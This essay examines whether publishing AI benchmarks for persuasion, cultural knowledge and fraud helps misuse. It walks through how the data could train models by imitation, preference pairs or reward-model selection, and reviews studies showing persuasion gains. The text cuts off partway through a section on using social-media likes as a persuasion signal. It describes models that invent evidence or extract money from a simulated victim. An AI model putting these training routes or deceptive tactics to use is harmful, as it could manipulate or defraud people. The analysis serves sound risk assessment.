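# The dual-use risk of publishing AI capability benchmarks: persuasion, culturally tailored misinformation and social engineering

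## What a benchmark contains and how it could become training material

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to check whether a new version improves on the last. Many benchmarks test mathematics or programming. Others test the social abilities of language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. These benchmarks measure how far a model can shift people's opinions, whether it can talk someone into handing over money, or how well it knows a country's customs. Such abilities are useful in teaching, health advice and sales, but they can also be used for propaganda and fraud, which is one reason developers want to measure them.

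Research or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. To measure persuasion, researchers have to collect examples of it, and usually judgements of which examples worked. Someone who wanted to spread misinformation tailored to one region, or to practise social engineering (deceiving people into giving up money, access or information), could in principle download this material and train a model on it. How much this would help depends first on what the researchers publish, which ranges from a bare list of questions to a working simulator with thousands of human ratings.

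### What researchers publish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the simplest evaluation as an input, a model's output and a rule for judging that output. An item is one task in the benchmark, together with any reference answer, label or rating for it. The grader is the person, program or model that scores the answers. A program can check whether code runs but not whether a message is convincing, so persuasion researchers rely on human readers, who are slow and expensive, or on a model that applies written criteria. Anthropic also advises test builders to write a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable.

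Some benchmark items are compact. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer what the people in an image believe and intend. Each of its 5,095 questions comes with four options, the letter of the correct one and a short explanation.

Other releases contain much more. For *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,323 social norms and asked 21 models which apply to everyone and which belong to one culture. They released the norms, the code, the models' outputs, and the instructions and verdicts of the model that graded those outputs. They had a scientific reason to release this much, because a grading model may favour certain answers, and outsiders can check for that only if they can grade the same outputs again.

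Conversational tests also need a partner for the model to talk to, and researchers often have a second language model play the user. LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources*, an online catalogue of persuasion datasets and tests, lists two such games from OpenAI. In MakeMePay, a model tries to get a simulated person to part with money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other party to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. The releases in the catalogue vary in how much they include. One entry offers 2,700 pairs of texts, checked by three human annotators, and a model trained to score which text in a pair is more persuasive. Another offers topics, prompts and code, but anyone using it has to generate the conversations themselves.

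### Four kinds of benchmark

Persuasion and fraud tests are capability benchmarks, so a higher score means a more capable model. The grader gives higher scores to arguments that persuade the reader or conversations that end in a payment. The scoring therefore already favors the behavior that a propagandist or fraudster would want from a model.

A safety benchmark is a set of harmful or risky requests, and a model scores well by refusing them. *PatchBench* (2026), for example, collects harmful and adversarial prompts for studying refusal. Such prompts show what a malicious user might ask for but do not include the answer. A release is more sensitive if it also includes outputs from models that complied.

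Datasets for detecting manipulative text contain finished examples of it. Researchers need many labelled examples to build a detector, and some have language models write them. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) introduces Persuaficial, a dataset of persuasive passages that four models paraphrased, rewrote or composed freely. Some of the rewrites deliberately make the persuasion subtle. On one English sample, GPT-4.1 Mini, used as a detector, had an F1 score of 0.76 on human-written passages and 0.49 on its own subtle rewrites. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Defenders can use that result to see where detection fails, but the same files are also a collection of persuasive text that a detector tends to miss.

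Tests of cultural knowledge can contain no persuasion. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,261 records on the customs of 75 countries. In an Indonesian record, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. The record gives the documented norm (hosts do not open gifts at once), a false norm that contradicts it, and two possible answers, one for each norm. Someone misusing these records would want the local knowledge that keeps a message from sounding foreign. That knowledge contributes less directly to harm than a tested argument or a working fraud simulator, and its value depends on how much it adds to persuasion.

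### From test to training set

A person who wants to train on any of this needs a model they can modify, such as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and fine-tune. They could then use the benchmark for training in three ways, each of which draws on a different part of the release.

**Examples to imitate.** Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on pairs of prompts and answers, so that it produces similar answers to similar prompts. A benchmark can supply the answers if it publishes reference solutions, human-written arguments, or outputs from a strong model. Arif and colleagues had a large model write a full reference answer for each of 5,984 records in their own benchmark, based on the documented norm, and then fine-tuned three open-weight models on those answers. When the prompt named only the country, the share of free-text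 advice that matched the documented norm rose by 4.5 to 11.8 percentage points. Part of the gain carried over to eight countries kept out of the training data, where the share rose by 3.6 to 8.0 points. Benchmark records can therefore be turned into effective training material, at least for cultural knowledge, though the gains were modest.

**Ratings turned into preferences.** This method needs judgements of answers as well as the answers themselves. These usually take the form of preference data, which pairs two answers to the same prompt and labels the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. If a dataset scores answers separately instead of comparing them, a trainer can pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The preferred answer only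 has to be better than the one it is paired with, even if neither is good.

A trainer can use such pairs directly or use them to build a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is. A reward model built from a limited number of human ratings can score any amount of new text. The trainer can use those scores for further training or to pick the best of many drafts, a technique that *Lecture 2*, from the same website as Lambert's book, calls rejection sampling. Researchers have already built something close to a reward model from public persuasion ratings. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), a language model scores each argument for six persuasion strategies, and a small network combines those scores with the reader's initial rating to predict a single value. The purpose there was to analyse arguments, but a trainer could use a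 similar predictor to select them.

Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, since different models write in different ways. Published ratings of arguments written by a 2024 model may therefore be less useful for training a newer one.

A benchmark can serve as a practice environment for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and is trained to repeat high-scoring behaviour. This requires a set of tasks and an automated grader, plus a simulated partner for conversational skills, but no example answers. Manning's *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a textbook chapter, points out that evaluation scores have the same structure as the signal a reinforcement learning algorithm uses, but treats it as an open question whether a given score works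 well in that role. Ordinary developers routinely use this connection. Anthropic, for example, lists giving researchers a metric to optimise among the benefits of evaluations.

A model trained against a simulated partner may get better at persuading the simulation without getting better at persuading people. In 2024, when Anthropic tried to replace human readers with models in a persuasion study, the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements. The company suspected that the models overrated their own arguments or were too easily persuaded. Current models may be better judges. Checking a simulator against human behaviour makes it a good test, but would also make it more useful for training.

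### One record, three uses

The routes are easier to see in a single record. This one is invented and harmless.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The town library should open on Sundays. |
| Argument | Many residents work from Monday to Saturday. Sunday is the one day they could bring their children to borrow books. |
| Reader's agreement before | 3 of 7 |
| Reader's agreement after | 5 of 7 |
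| Attitude change | 5 − 3 = +2 |

The record has the same form as the real claims, arguments and scores that Anthropic released for *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024).

As a measurement, the +2 is one data point about whoever wrote the argument, and a weak one, because the reader may have been inattentive or eager to please. Researchers therefore have several readers rate each argument, average the changes over many arguments, and compare one model's average with another's, all without training a model.

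A trainer can turn the record into a training example by using the claim as the prompt and the argument as the answer to imitate. The ratings are not part of the example, but the trainer can use them to select only the arguments that shifted readers' opinions.

To turn this record into a preference label, the trainer needs a second record about the same claim. Suppose a reader of another argument, "Other towns open their libraries on Sundays", rated the claim 4 both before and after reading it, a change of 0. The trainer labels the argument about working families as the preferred answer and the one about other towns as the rejected answer. The trainer can also train a reward model to predict the +2 and the 0 directly, without pairing the records. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's records both as examples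 and as preference pairs.

Any flaw in the measurement carries over to the label. For example, a reader who starts at 6 on a 7-point scale can rise by only one point, however good the argument, so a comparison between two arguments may partly reflect who read them. Evaluators can average out much of this effect when they compare whole models, but a trainer who builds each pair from a few ratings can average out less of it.

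The record alone cannot serve as a practice environment, because it contains no responses to new arguments. But a developer with enough such records could use them to train a reward model that grades new arguments, so a static dataset can also support reinforcement learning.

If a benchmark contains only claims, such as "The town library should open on Sundays", a model has no arguments to imitate and a trainer cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. A trainer likewise learns nothing about Indonesia from the question of what the host of an Indonesian birthday party should do with the present until someone supplies the norm. For the persuasion claims, the trainer would have to obtain arguments and recruit readers to rate them, and human judgement is the costly part. Lambert uses a contract of about $500,000 as his example of a smaller purchase of preference data from a commercial supplier.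 A persuasion study collects far fewer ratings than that, but human judgement is still the costly part.

A list of questions without answers can still be useful for training. The choice of prompts determines which topics a model is trained on, and Lambert names prompt writing as one of the main things developers now pay people to do. A trainer can also ask a strong model to write the missing answers, and many teams already use AI feedback in place of human ratings. These substitutes make a partial release closer in usefulness to a full one, but they work less well when the missing part is evidence about people, such as which argument changed a real reader's mind, or local knowledge that the substitute model lacks.

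### What benchmark developers say about the risk

Benchmark developers now raise the problem, usually in the ethics statement at the end of a paper, but they worry about different misuses. Liang and colleagues considered that someone might use their results to craft inputs that exploit models' cultural blind spots, but judged that the benefit of open evaluation outweighed this risk. Al Nazi and colleagues were concerned that the ability itself could serve manipulative social engineering.

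Several statements address training directly. The statement in *PatchBench* discourages using the data to train models to comply with harmful requests. Arif and colleagues rule out training a model to state their false norms as facts, and Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, ask users not to train on the misleading narratives in their benchmark, ManBench. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) extends the concern to everyday advice. Its documentation, which covers fictional scenarios, model responses and scores, cautions against training on the data without considering how much empathy the answers show.

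*When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda written by language models, acknowledges that publication could inform malicious actors but expects the help to be marginal. Its fine-tuning dataset is available on request. Cheng and colleagues (2026) built *LifeBench* to test long-term memory using synthetic records of people's lives. They list training manipulation systems and generating deceptive personas for social engineering among its possible misuses. The licence prohibits harmful use, but they concede that they cannot fully prevent it.

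## The arguments for restricting release and for publishing

The ethics statements in benchmark papers are brief. People concerned about the dangers of advanced AI have debated at greater length whether to publish tests of what models can do, in essays and comment threads on forums such as LessWrong. Most of them worried that better tests would speed up AI development. Few wrote about propaganda or fraud, so some of their arguments apply only partly to persuasion benchmarks.

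### The case for restricting release

Someone who wants to keep a persuasion, fraud or cultural benchmark out of general circulation can argue as follows.

1. The material is useful for training. Arguments with human ratings, or a simulated victim with an automatic score, give a trainer much of what they need to make a model more persuasive.
2. Models trained this way affect people. They change more minds or obtain more money outside the laboratory, and some of the people affected come to harm.
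3. The material is hard to replace. Human judgements are expensive and local knowledge takes local informants, so many of the people who would misuse a benchmark could not build one.
4. Nobody can undo publication. Authors can take down their own copy of a dataset but not the copies that other people have made.

Publication adds much marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what the same people could do without the release, only if the claims about training, effect and replacement all hold. It adds little if the data is poor for training, the trained model persuades nobody, or a fraudster can buy something just as good. Irreversibility matters because authors have to decide while they are still unsure about those three claims. They can release a withheld dataset later but cannot take back a published one, so uncertainty is a reason to wait. This reasoning assumes that waiting does little harm,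 which supporters of publication deny.

People who build persuasion tests also worry about harm. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers believe persuasion can foster disinformation and push people to act against their own interests.

The LessWrong post *What's the deal with evals* ("evals" are evaluations) argues that although everything worth doing is slightly dual-use, a new test of model abilities also gives AI companies another score to raise. Anyone who builds one should therefore have to show that it helps defenders more than it helps everyone else, and that the companies would not have built it anyway. A persuasion benchmark could fail on both counts, since companies that sell writing and marketing tools have their own reasons to measure persuasion.

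### The 2024 exchange on predicting persuasiveness

One discussion on LessWrong dealt directly with persuasion. It followed *Can We Predict Persuasiveness Better Than Anthropic?* (2024), in which Lennart Finke, a statistics student, used Anthropic's published dataset to check the company's finding that models judge persuasiveness poorly. He gave language models a claim, a reader's initial rating and an argument, and asked them to predict the reader's rating afterwards.

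The answer matters for misuse because an operator who generates many messages and sends only the most effective ones needs a cheap predictor of what persuades, which the post was trying to build. Finke thought this kind of selection was the main danger of automated persuasion, more than models' ability to post more messages than people can. Sending fewer messages would also reduce spending on evading the systems that detect automated accounts.

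One commenter objected that any contribution to understanding and measuring persuasion "is literally directly contributing to dangerous capabilities". The commenter was unsure what would happen if such work stopped, and asked whether people would fail to notice models becoming more persuasive without these tests. The commenter also asked what the safety case for the research was.

Finke replied that he had been conflicted about whether to discuss this in the post. He was thinking of a totalitarian government's agents building software around openly available models to send people private messages on Facebook. He expected that, without research, outsiders would see such systems improve without knowing why or how. He conceded that predicting persuasion was dangerous, but said it was one of the few dangerous abilities with a defensive use, since an email program could warn readers about a manipulative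 message and offer to rephrase it. He agreed that researchers should consider keeping any improvement on his baseline closed and showing it only to safety organisations. A further comment in the thread made the broader point that precise measures of worrying abilities are valuable, but many of the tests that provide them are unsafe to publish.

Nobody in the exchange proposed to stop measuring persuasion, and everyone accepted that some results should stay private. Finke's code repository, *persuasion-prediction* (2024), is public under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so his proposal applied only to better methods that someone might develop later. Researchers who follow the proposal would have to recognise a dangerous improvement before publishing it. Finke could test Anthropic's remark only because the company had released its arguments and ratings, which is an argument for openness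 that none of the participants made.

### Benchmarks as targets

A broader objection to capability evaluations is that developers optimise their models for them. One commenter thought such evaluations "probably net negative by default" unless their builders work to prevent this, at a minimum by never giving AI companies direct access. The comment appeared under Daniel Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village*, which asked donors to support a project where AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public view.

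A benchmark can contribute to harm without anyone intending it, because a research team changes its model, runs the test again, keeps whatever raised the score and repeats. Another participant answered with a reversal test, asking whether people should suppress information about what AI can do if it is bad to tell the public. The commenter replied that this was a different question, since sharing what a company already knows about its models seemed fine. In the commenter's view, the harm came from a test that is easy to repeat, because developers can use each run to check whether their last change worked. Another objection to *My pitch for the AI Village* was that ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, had set off the rapid progress in AI a little more than a decade earlier.

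Under this objection, even people who use a persuasion benchmark legitimately could do harm. Suppose a company fine-tunes a sales assistant until it scores well on a public persuasion test. The company has broken no rule, but a fraudster who rents or copies the assistant gets the improvement too.

A LessWrong discussion, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain...*, shows that the case for publishing a benchmark depends on the ability it tests. One participant was comfortable with tests of bioweapons knowledge, because a company that uses them to improve its product has a commercial reason to make it safer. That argument is weaker for persuasion, because many customers would pay for a chatbot that writes persuasive copy, while few want one that can design a pathogen. Even for weapons, another participant, who had worked on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related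 to weapons of mass destruction, was not reassured and did not want anyone to use it to make a model better at building bioweapons.

Others in the same discussion thought the worry was overstated. They argued that large AI companies already have internal tests, so a public one mainly informs everybody else, and that a shortage of benchmarks does not hold developers back. One recalled an argument that a particular benchmark was of limited use for training because it covered only a small part of its subject. These replies are convincing for the largest companies, but less so for a small group with an open-weight model and no testing department, which might learn a good deal from someone else's test.

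### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication can also set out their case in four steps.

1. Outsiders can check claims about dangerous abilities. A company that says its new model is safe to sell has an interest in the answer, and other people can test the claim only if they have the tasks and the scoring method.
2. Defenders and speakers of neglected languages gain most. University groups, fraud investigators and small fact-checking organisations often cannot afford to collect their own data, and companies have little commercial reason to test models in languages with few paying users.
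3. Capable adversaries can build their own data. A state propaganda agency can hire writers and raters, and a fraud gang learns from every attempt whether the victim paid.
4. Secrecy concentrates knowledge in a few firms. If only developers hold the tests, then governments, journalists and the public have to take their word for what the models can do.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) provide an example of outside testing in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in survey experiments with 19,145 people, citing persistent concern about models swaying political views and the need to reassess the risk with newer models. A developer that tests only its own models cannot make this comparison. It requires a method that someone can apply to all the models, and other researchers need the details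 of that method to repeat the work on later models.

Publishing a test can also improve it, because outsiders can find its faults, and it allows other developers to adopt the test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argues that governments, regulators and society need reliable measurements of AI capabilities, and worries that current evaluations are not mature enough to provide them. Secret tests are an especially weak basis for legislation, because citizens cannot examine the evidence for the restrictions they are asked to accept.

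Public data can also let researchers study persuasive ability without experimenting on people. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) extended an existing collection of debates, votes and information about the voters for this purpose. Finke similarly noted that simulated readers can be used in many persuasion experiments that would be unethical to run on real ones. But propagandists would also want to test messages without recruiting participants.

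Supporters of publishing who argue that restriction concentrates access can borrow from the debate about open-weight models. Jeff Kaufman's *Public Weights?* describes a world in which people can reach language models only through a few cautious, highly regulated organisations as "a massive loss of potential". But Kaufman saw no safe way to avoid that outcome while users could trivially remove a model's safeguards. A person can therefore take the harm of concentration seriously and still favour restriction.

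Restricting release may also backfire. Persuasion data is an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons why visible attempts to suppress information can spread it further: censorship is interesting in itself, it offends people, and it suggests that the hidden material is worth having. Researchers who announce that their fraud dataset is too dangerous to release could attract the people they want to keep out. They can reduce this risk by withholding the data without advertising how powerful it is.

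The arguments for publishing and for restricting release assume different adversaries. Supporters of publication argue that states and organised criminals can collect their own data, so a restriction would hardly slow them. Supporters of restriction worry about people who cannot collect their own. Some of these people have no technical skill and could not train a model on a benchmark anyway, so publication matters most for those who can fine-tune an open-weight model but cannot pay for thousands of human judgements. The two sides disagree partly about how large this last group is and what else it could use.

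### Christiano's argument for sharing capability information

Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues that researchers should share their tasks and evaluation frameworks, their results for particular systems, and their observations of what those systems did well or badly, even though this might draw more investment into AI. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, had asked him to set out his views publicly. The team was testing whether AI systems could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

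One of Christiano's reasons was specific to agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. He thought progress on them might be neutral or even good for safety, because people can follow the steps. This has little bearing on persuasion. His more relevant reason was that developers who underestimate their own systems will take too few precautions, for example against theft, and that even a careful company can fail if it misjudges what its model can do. He also expected evidence of dangerous abilities to be a major influence on how governments respond, and thought that clearer evidence would make reckless policies harder to defend.

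In what he called a wild guess, he put these benefits at five to ten times the harm from faster AI progress. He argued that the people driving progress already know their models well, so published information mostly reaches people outside the field. He also gave the most direct answer to the argument from irreversibility by rejecting the idea that secrecy is the cautious default. Limiting public understanding could itself be catastrophic, he argued, so authors should compare the harms and benefits of each option instead of waiting until they are certain.

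Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI systems taking control, and his estimate does not include the cost of misuse by people. His argument that information mostly reaches outsiders also applies differently to fraud, because fraudsters are outsiders too. The argument about governments applies better, but it supports publishing results more clearly than it supports publishing data. A minister can act on a report that a model has become more persuasive without seeing the arguments the model wrote. The minister does need a reason to trust the report, and independent researchers can provide one if they have access to the underlying data, publicly or in confidence.

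Later in 2023, before offering grants for research on model capabilities, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy surveyed 47 senior people working to reduce existential risk from AI on a similar question. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023) reports that 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive about the grants, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 said they felt torn at first. The result is weak evidence on releasing persuasion data, because the question was about speeding up AI and because Cotra chose the recipients and told them she expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. It does show that openness about capabilities had broad support among people who take AI risk seriously.

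Jonathan Uesato was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of general ones, because they focus more on safety and contribute less directly to overall progress. Persuasion is hard to place in this distinction because it is both a dangerous capability and a commercial one. Nate Soares had no settled view. He accepted that people need to see what AI systems can do, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appeared. If Soares is right, publication would inform governments without changing what they do, which would remove a major part of the benefit Christiano described.

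### Choosing which components to publish

Much of this debate is about whether to publish or withhold a benchmark as a whole. An intermediate view is that authors should decide separately about each part: the method, the scores, the items, the human ratings, the models' outputs and any simulator. ARC Evals did something like this in 2023, when it left transcripts, details of the agents and detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses out of a report on tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

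Evaluators can also publish scores in less detail. One reader of Christiano's essay feared that companies would compete for the best result on the ARC tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score any model reached on each task. A member of the team answered that the report gave the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. Either method would show the public how far AI has come while giving companies less of a ranking to compete over. It would also hide which company's model is the most dangerous, which customers and regulators have good reason to want to know.

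Authors can also separate tests by the behaviour they reward. In the discussion of *What's the deal with evals*, Lech Mazur, who had built eight benchmarks, sorted them by whether a higher score would help or harm safety. His deception benchmark measures both how effective a model's disinformation is, which would probably be harmful to improve, and how well a model resists disinformation, which could be beneficial to improve. This sorting is a sensible first check, but a test of resistance still has to contain disinformation, so authors should also check what is in the files.

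Even if nobody misuses them, published questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memory. Some developers therefore publish example items and keep a private test set for scoring.

Publishing only the method and the average score carries little risk, but outsiders cannot check the average without the arguments and individual ratings. Those are also the most useful parts for someone training a model to persuade. The intermediate view therefore narrows the dispute to those parts, but an author still has to judge how much harm publishing them would add.

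### The points on which the sides part

Both sides accept that persuasion can do harm and that somebody should measure it. They differ on five points of fact.

1. **Training value.** Supporters of restriction expect published arguments and ratings to make a model more persuasive. Supporters of publication expect little gain from a small, narrow dataset. The relevant comparison is with the same model before training and with other material that the trainer could have used.
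2. **Effect on people.** A model can improve on a benchmark without having more influence outside it. The case for restriction needs the improvement to reach real readers, and to change what they believe or do for long enough to matter.
3. **What cultural or fraud material adds.** Local knowledge may make a message more convincing, or it may only make it sound less foreign. A fraud simulator may teach a model to deceive people or only to beat the simulator. If either kind of material adds little, the case for restricting it is weak even if rated arguments are dangerous.
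4. **What adversaries already have.** One commenter on Christiano's essay made this the main question: would people have done the same thing anyway? Propagandists and fraudsters may already have capable models, their own records of what works and commercial marketing data. The more they have, the less a benchmark adds.
5. **Whether restrictions work.** Restriction has costs for honest researchers, so it has to keep the material from at least some of the people who would misuse it, or delay them. It fails if applicants can lie about their purpose, if approved users pass on copies, or if someone can rebuild the missing parts from the published paper with the help of a strong model.

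## Does training on published persuasion data make a model more persuasive?

Researchers can directly test whether persuasion data makes a model more persuasive by training a model on it and comparing how much text the model wrote before and after training changes readers' opinions. This takes hundreds or thousands of readers, so many research groups test their models on other language models instead. Only two of the five training studies below measured opinion change in people.

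### A small model trained on Anthropic's arguments

The dataset that Anthropic released in 2024 contains arguments for 56 opinion claims, two opposing claims on each of 28 topics such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Some readers also saw control claims of plain fact, such as the freezing point of water, which are not among the 56. Three people wrote an argument for each opinion claim, and five Claude models wrote arguments in four styles. If each model wrote one argument per claim in each style, the total is about 1,300 arguments, nearly nine in ten of them by models. Three readers rated each argument, and the study had 3,832 participants.

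One of the four styles allowed the models to invent facts and sources, and it was the most persuasive overall. Anyone who trains a model on the whole dataset is therefore also training it on fabricated evidence.

Dalmiere and colleagues started from an open-weight Meta model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small by current standards. They trained it in three stages and kept a copy after each. They first trained it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, then used supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's claims and arguments. Finally, they turned Anthropic's ratings into preference pairs and trained the model to favour arguments that had moved readers more.

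They then recruited 835 adults in the United States and randomly assigned each to read text from one of the three copies, text from OpenAI's GPT-4, or a single neutral sentence stating the position. Each participant gave ratings on ten political questions, including statehood for Puerto Rico and the future of the penny, before and after reading. The models adapted their texts to each reader's background, politics and values, while the neutral sentence was the same for everyone.

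| Text that participants read | Mean attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages only | 0.103 |
| Same model after supervised fine-tuning on persuasion data | 0.178 |
| Same model after further preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the persuasion data raised the mean attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178, a small to moderate effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Agreement also rose slightly after the neutral sentence, perhaps because some participants guessed what the researchers hoped to see. With that rise subtracted, the model's effect more than doubled, from about 0.05 to about 0.12. Dalmiere and colleagues do not give the range of the agreement scale, so readers cannot tell how large these changes are relative to the full scale.

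Preference training added 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their answers, a true gain of up to about 0.06 would still fit the data, so the result does not prove that ratings are useless for training. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the dataset during supervised fine-tuning, since the preference pairs came from the same arguments. The ratings were also a weak signal, because only three people rated each argument and most readers in Anthropic's study either did not change their view or changed it by one point.

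The training stage that made the model more persuasive used the claims and arguments but not the ratings, so withholding the ratings from publication would not have prevented the gain. The arguments are also easier to replace than the ratings, because Claude models wrote most of them.

### How far the result can be trusted

The main weakness is the comparison model. Before it saw any persuasion data, it had learned to imitate conspiracy pages, which may have made its writing worse. Anthropic's dataset consists of orderly arguments of about 250 words, and training on them may simply have taught the model to write orderly arguments again. The experiment could not rule this out because it had no group reading texts from the original Llama model, and none reading texts from a model trained on other argumentative writing, such as newspaper editorials. The study shows that this model became more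 persuasive, but not that the persuasion dataset did something ordinary essays could not.

The GPT-4 result is also hard to explain. GPT-4 had the same information about each reader and an instruction to persuade, yet its texts moved people no more than one neutral sentence did. The small fine-tuned model may really be much more persuasive than the far larger commercial one. But something in the set-up may have made GPT-4's texts unusually weak, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about what training adds to a good model.

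The researchers did not preregister the study, which they attribute to an oversight. They say they settled the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, but readers have only their statement as evidence.

The planned statistical analysis relied on three assumptions, none of which held: that errors follow a bell curve, that all groups vary equally, and that a reader's starting opinion matters equally in every group. The simple comparison between the model before and after supervised fine-tuning depends much less on these assumptions, because both groups had more than 160 people and varied by similar amounts, so the gain of 0.075 probably still holds.

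The supplementary analysis is less reliable. According to it, the model with preference training moved a typical reader 0.121 less than the model without it, although the two models' averages are almost equal. That difference nearly matches the gap between the neutral sentence and the persuasion-trained model, so the groups may be mislabelled in the analysis.

The effect also varied by topic. Across all five groups, opinions moved most on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico (0.22) and on enlarging the Supreme Court (0.18). They moved least on whether social media makes people stupid and whether officials should earn the minimum wage (both about 0.02). Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less. If so, an average over ten familiar national issues could understate how persuasive a model would be on an obscure local one.

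### Imitation and selection in a larger experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested training for persuasion on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three preregistered experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

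The researchers used conversations from the first experiment, whose effects were known, to train models in two ways. They fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted several replies and the reward model chose which one to send.

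Imitation raised persuasion by 0.26 points on the 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Given that p-value, a true gain of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely. Selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points, averaged over a small and a large Llama model. The small model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9. That made it as persuasive as, or slightly more persuasive than, GPT-4o as OpenAI offered it in August 2024, a far larger and more expensive model.

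Hackenburg and colleagues also measured other ways of making a model more persuasive. Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of giving it no particular strategy, added 2.29 points without any training, about as much as the 2.32 points from selection. Selection's gain was additional to the instruction's, because the reward model chose among replies written under the same instruction. Using ten times more computing power in a model's original training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.50 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

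Selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89. Selection probably reduced accuracy because the most persuasive conversations were full of information. It added about one checkable claim per conversation, and the models and instructions that produced the most claims generally also produced less accurate claims.

Falsehood itself did not seem to make claims more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, its accuracy fell further, but it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. This may not conflict with Anthropic's finding that the most persuasive style was the one that allowed invention, because Anthropic compared it with styles that asked for logic or rhetoric, and none of those pushed the model to supply as many facts as it could. Permission to invent may have helped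 mainly by letting the models supply more apparent evidence.

A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. However, the participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, detailed political discussion with a chatbot outside a study.

### Why the two studies disagree about imitation

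Dalmiere and colleagues found that training a model to imitate published arguments clearly made it more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no benefit from imitating successful conversations. The most likely explanation is that the studies started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues first trained their Llama models on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so the comparison model could already hold a coherent discussion and follow an instruction to persuade. In Dalmiere and colleagues' smaller study, the comparison model had last been trained on conspiracy pages, so it had more room to improve.

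Written arguments and conversations also differ as training examples. A model can copy a complete written argument, but the right reply in a conversation depends on what the other person has just said, so copying earlier replies may not help much with a new person. A conversation can also rank among the most persuasive partly because the participant was easy to persuade, which a model cannot reproduce by imitating the replies.

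Chance may also have played a part. The comparison in the smaller study rests on 339 people, while the experiment on imitation and selection had 27,605. The larger study is the better guide to whether imitation improves a model that already works well, although it tested conversations rather than single messages.

The two studies' findings on human ratings also seem to conflict. The ratings added nothing measurable in the smaller study, but the successful reward model in the larger one was based on them. An obvious difference is the amount of data. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 15 times as many conversations as Anthropic had participants, and their reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far. A public dataset with a few thousand noisy ratings may be too small for this method.

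Hackenburg and colleagues put their code and replication materials, including the full list of issues, on GitHub, but do not specify whether the materials include the conversations or the fine-tuned Llama models. They could not have published the reward model's parameters, because it is a version of GPT-4o that they trained through OpenAI's service. The conversations would be the most sensitive part to release because, unlike the list of issues, they could be combined with the recorded opinions to train a similar reward model.

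### Likes as a substitute for human ratings

Likes on social media are a cheaper signal of persuasiveness than the judgments of paid readers. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, built the benchmark PersuasionBench from 180 million tweets by company accounts. They found 1.58 million pairs of tweets that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. Another 135,000 pairs match tweets from different accounts of the same company, such as Samsung's accounts for India and Kenya, so that a model can practise rewriting a message for another audience.

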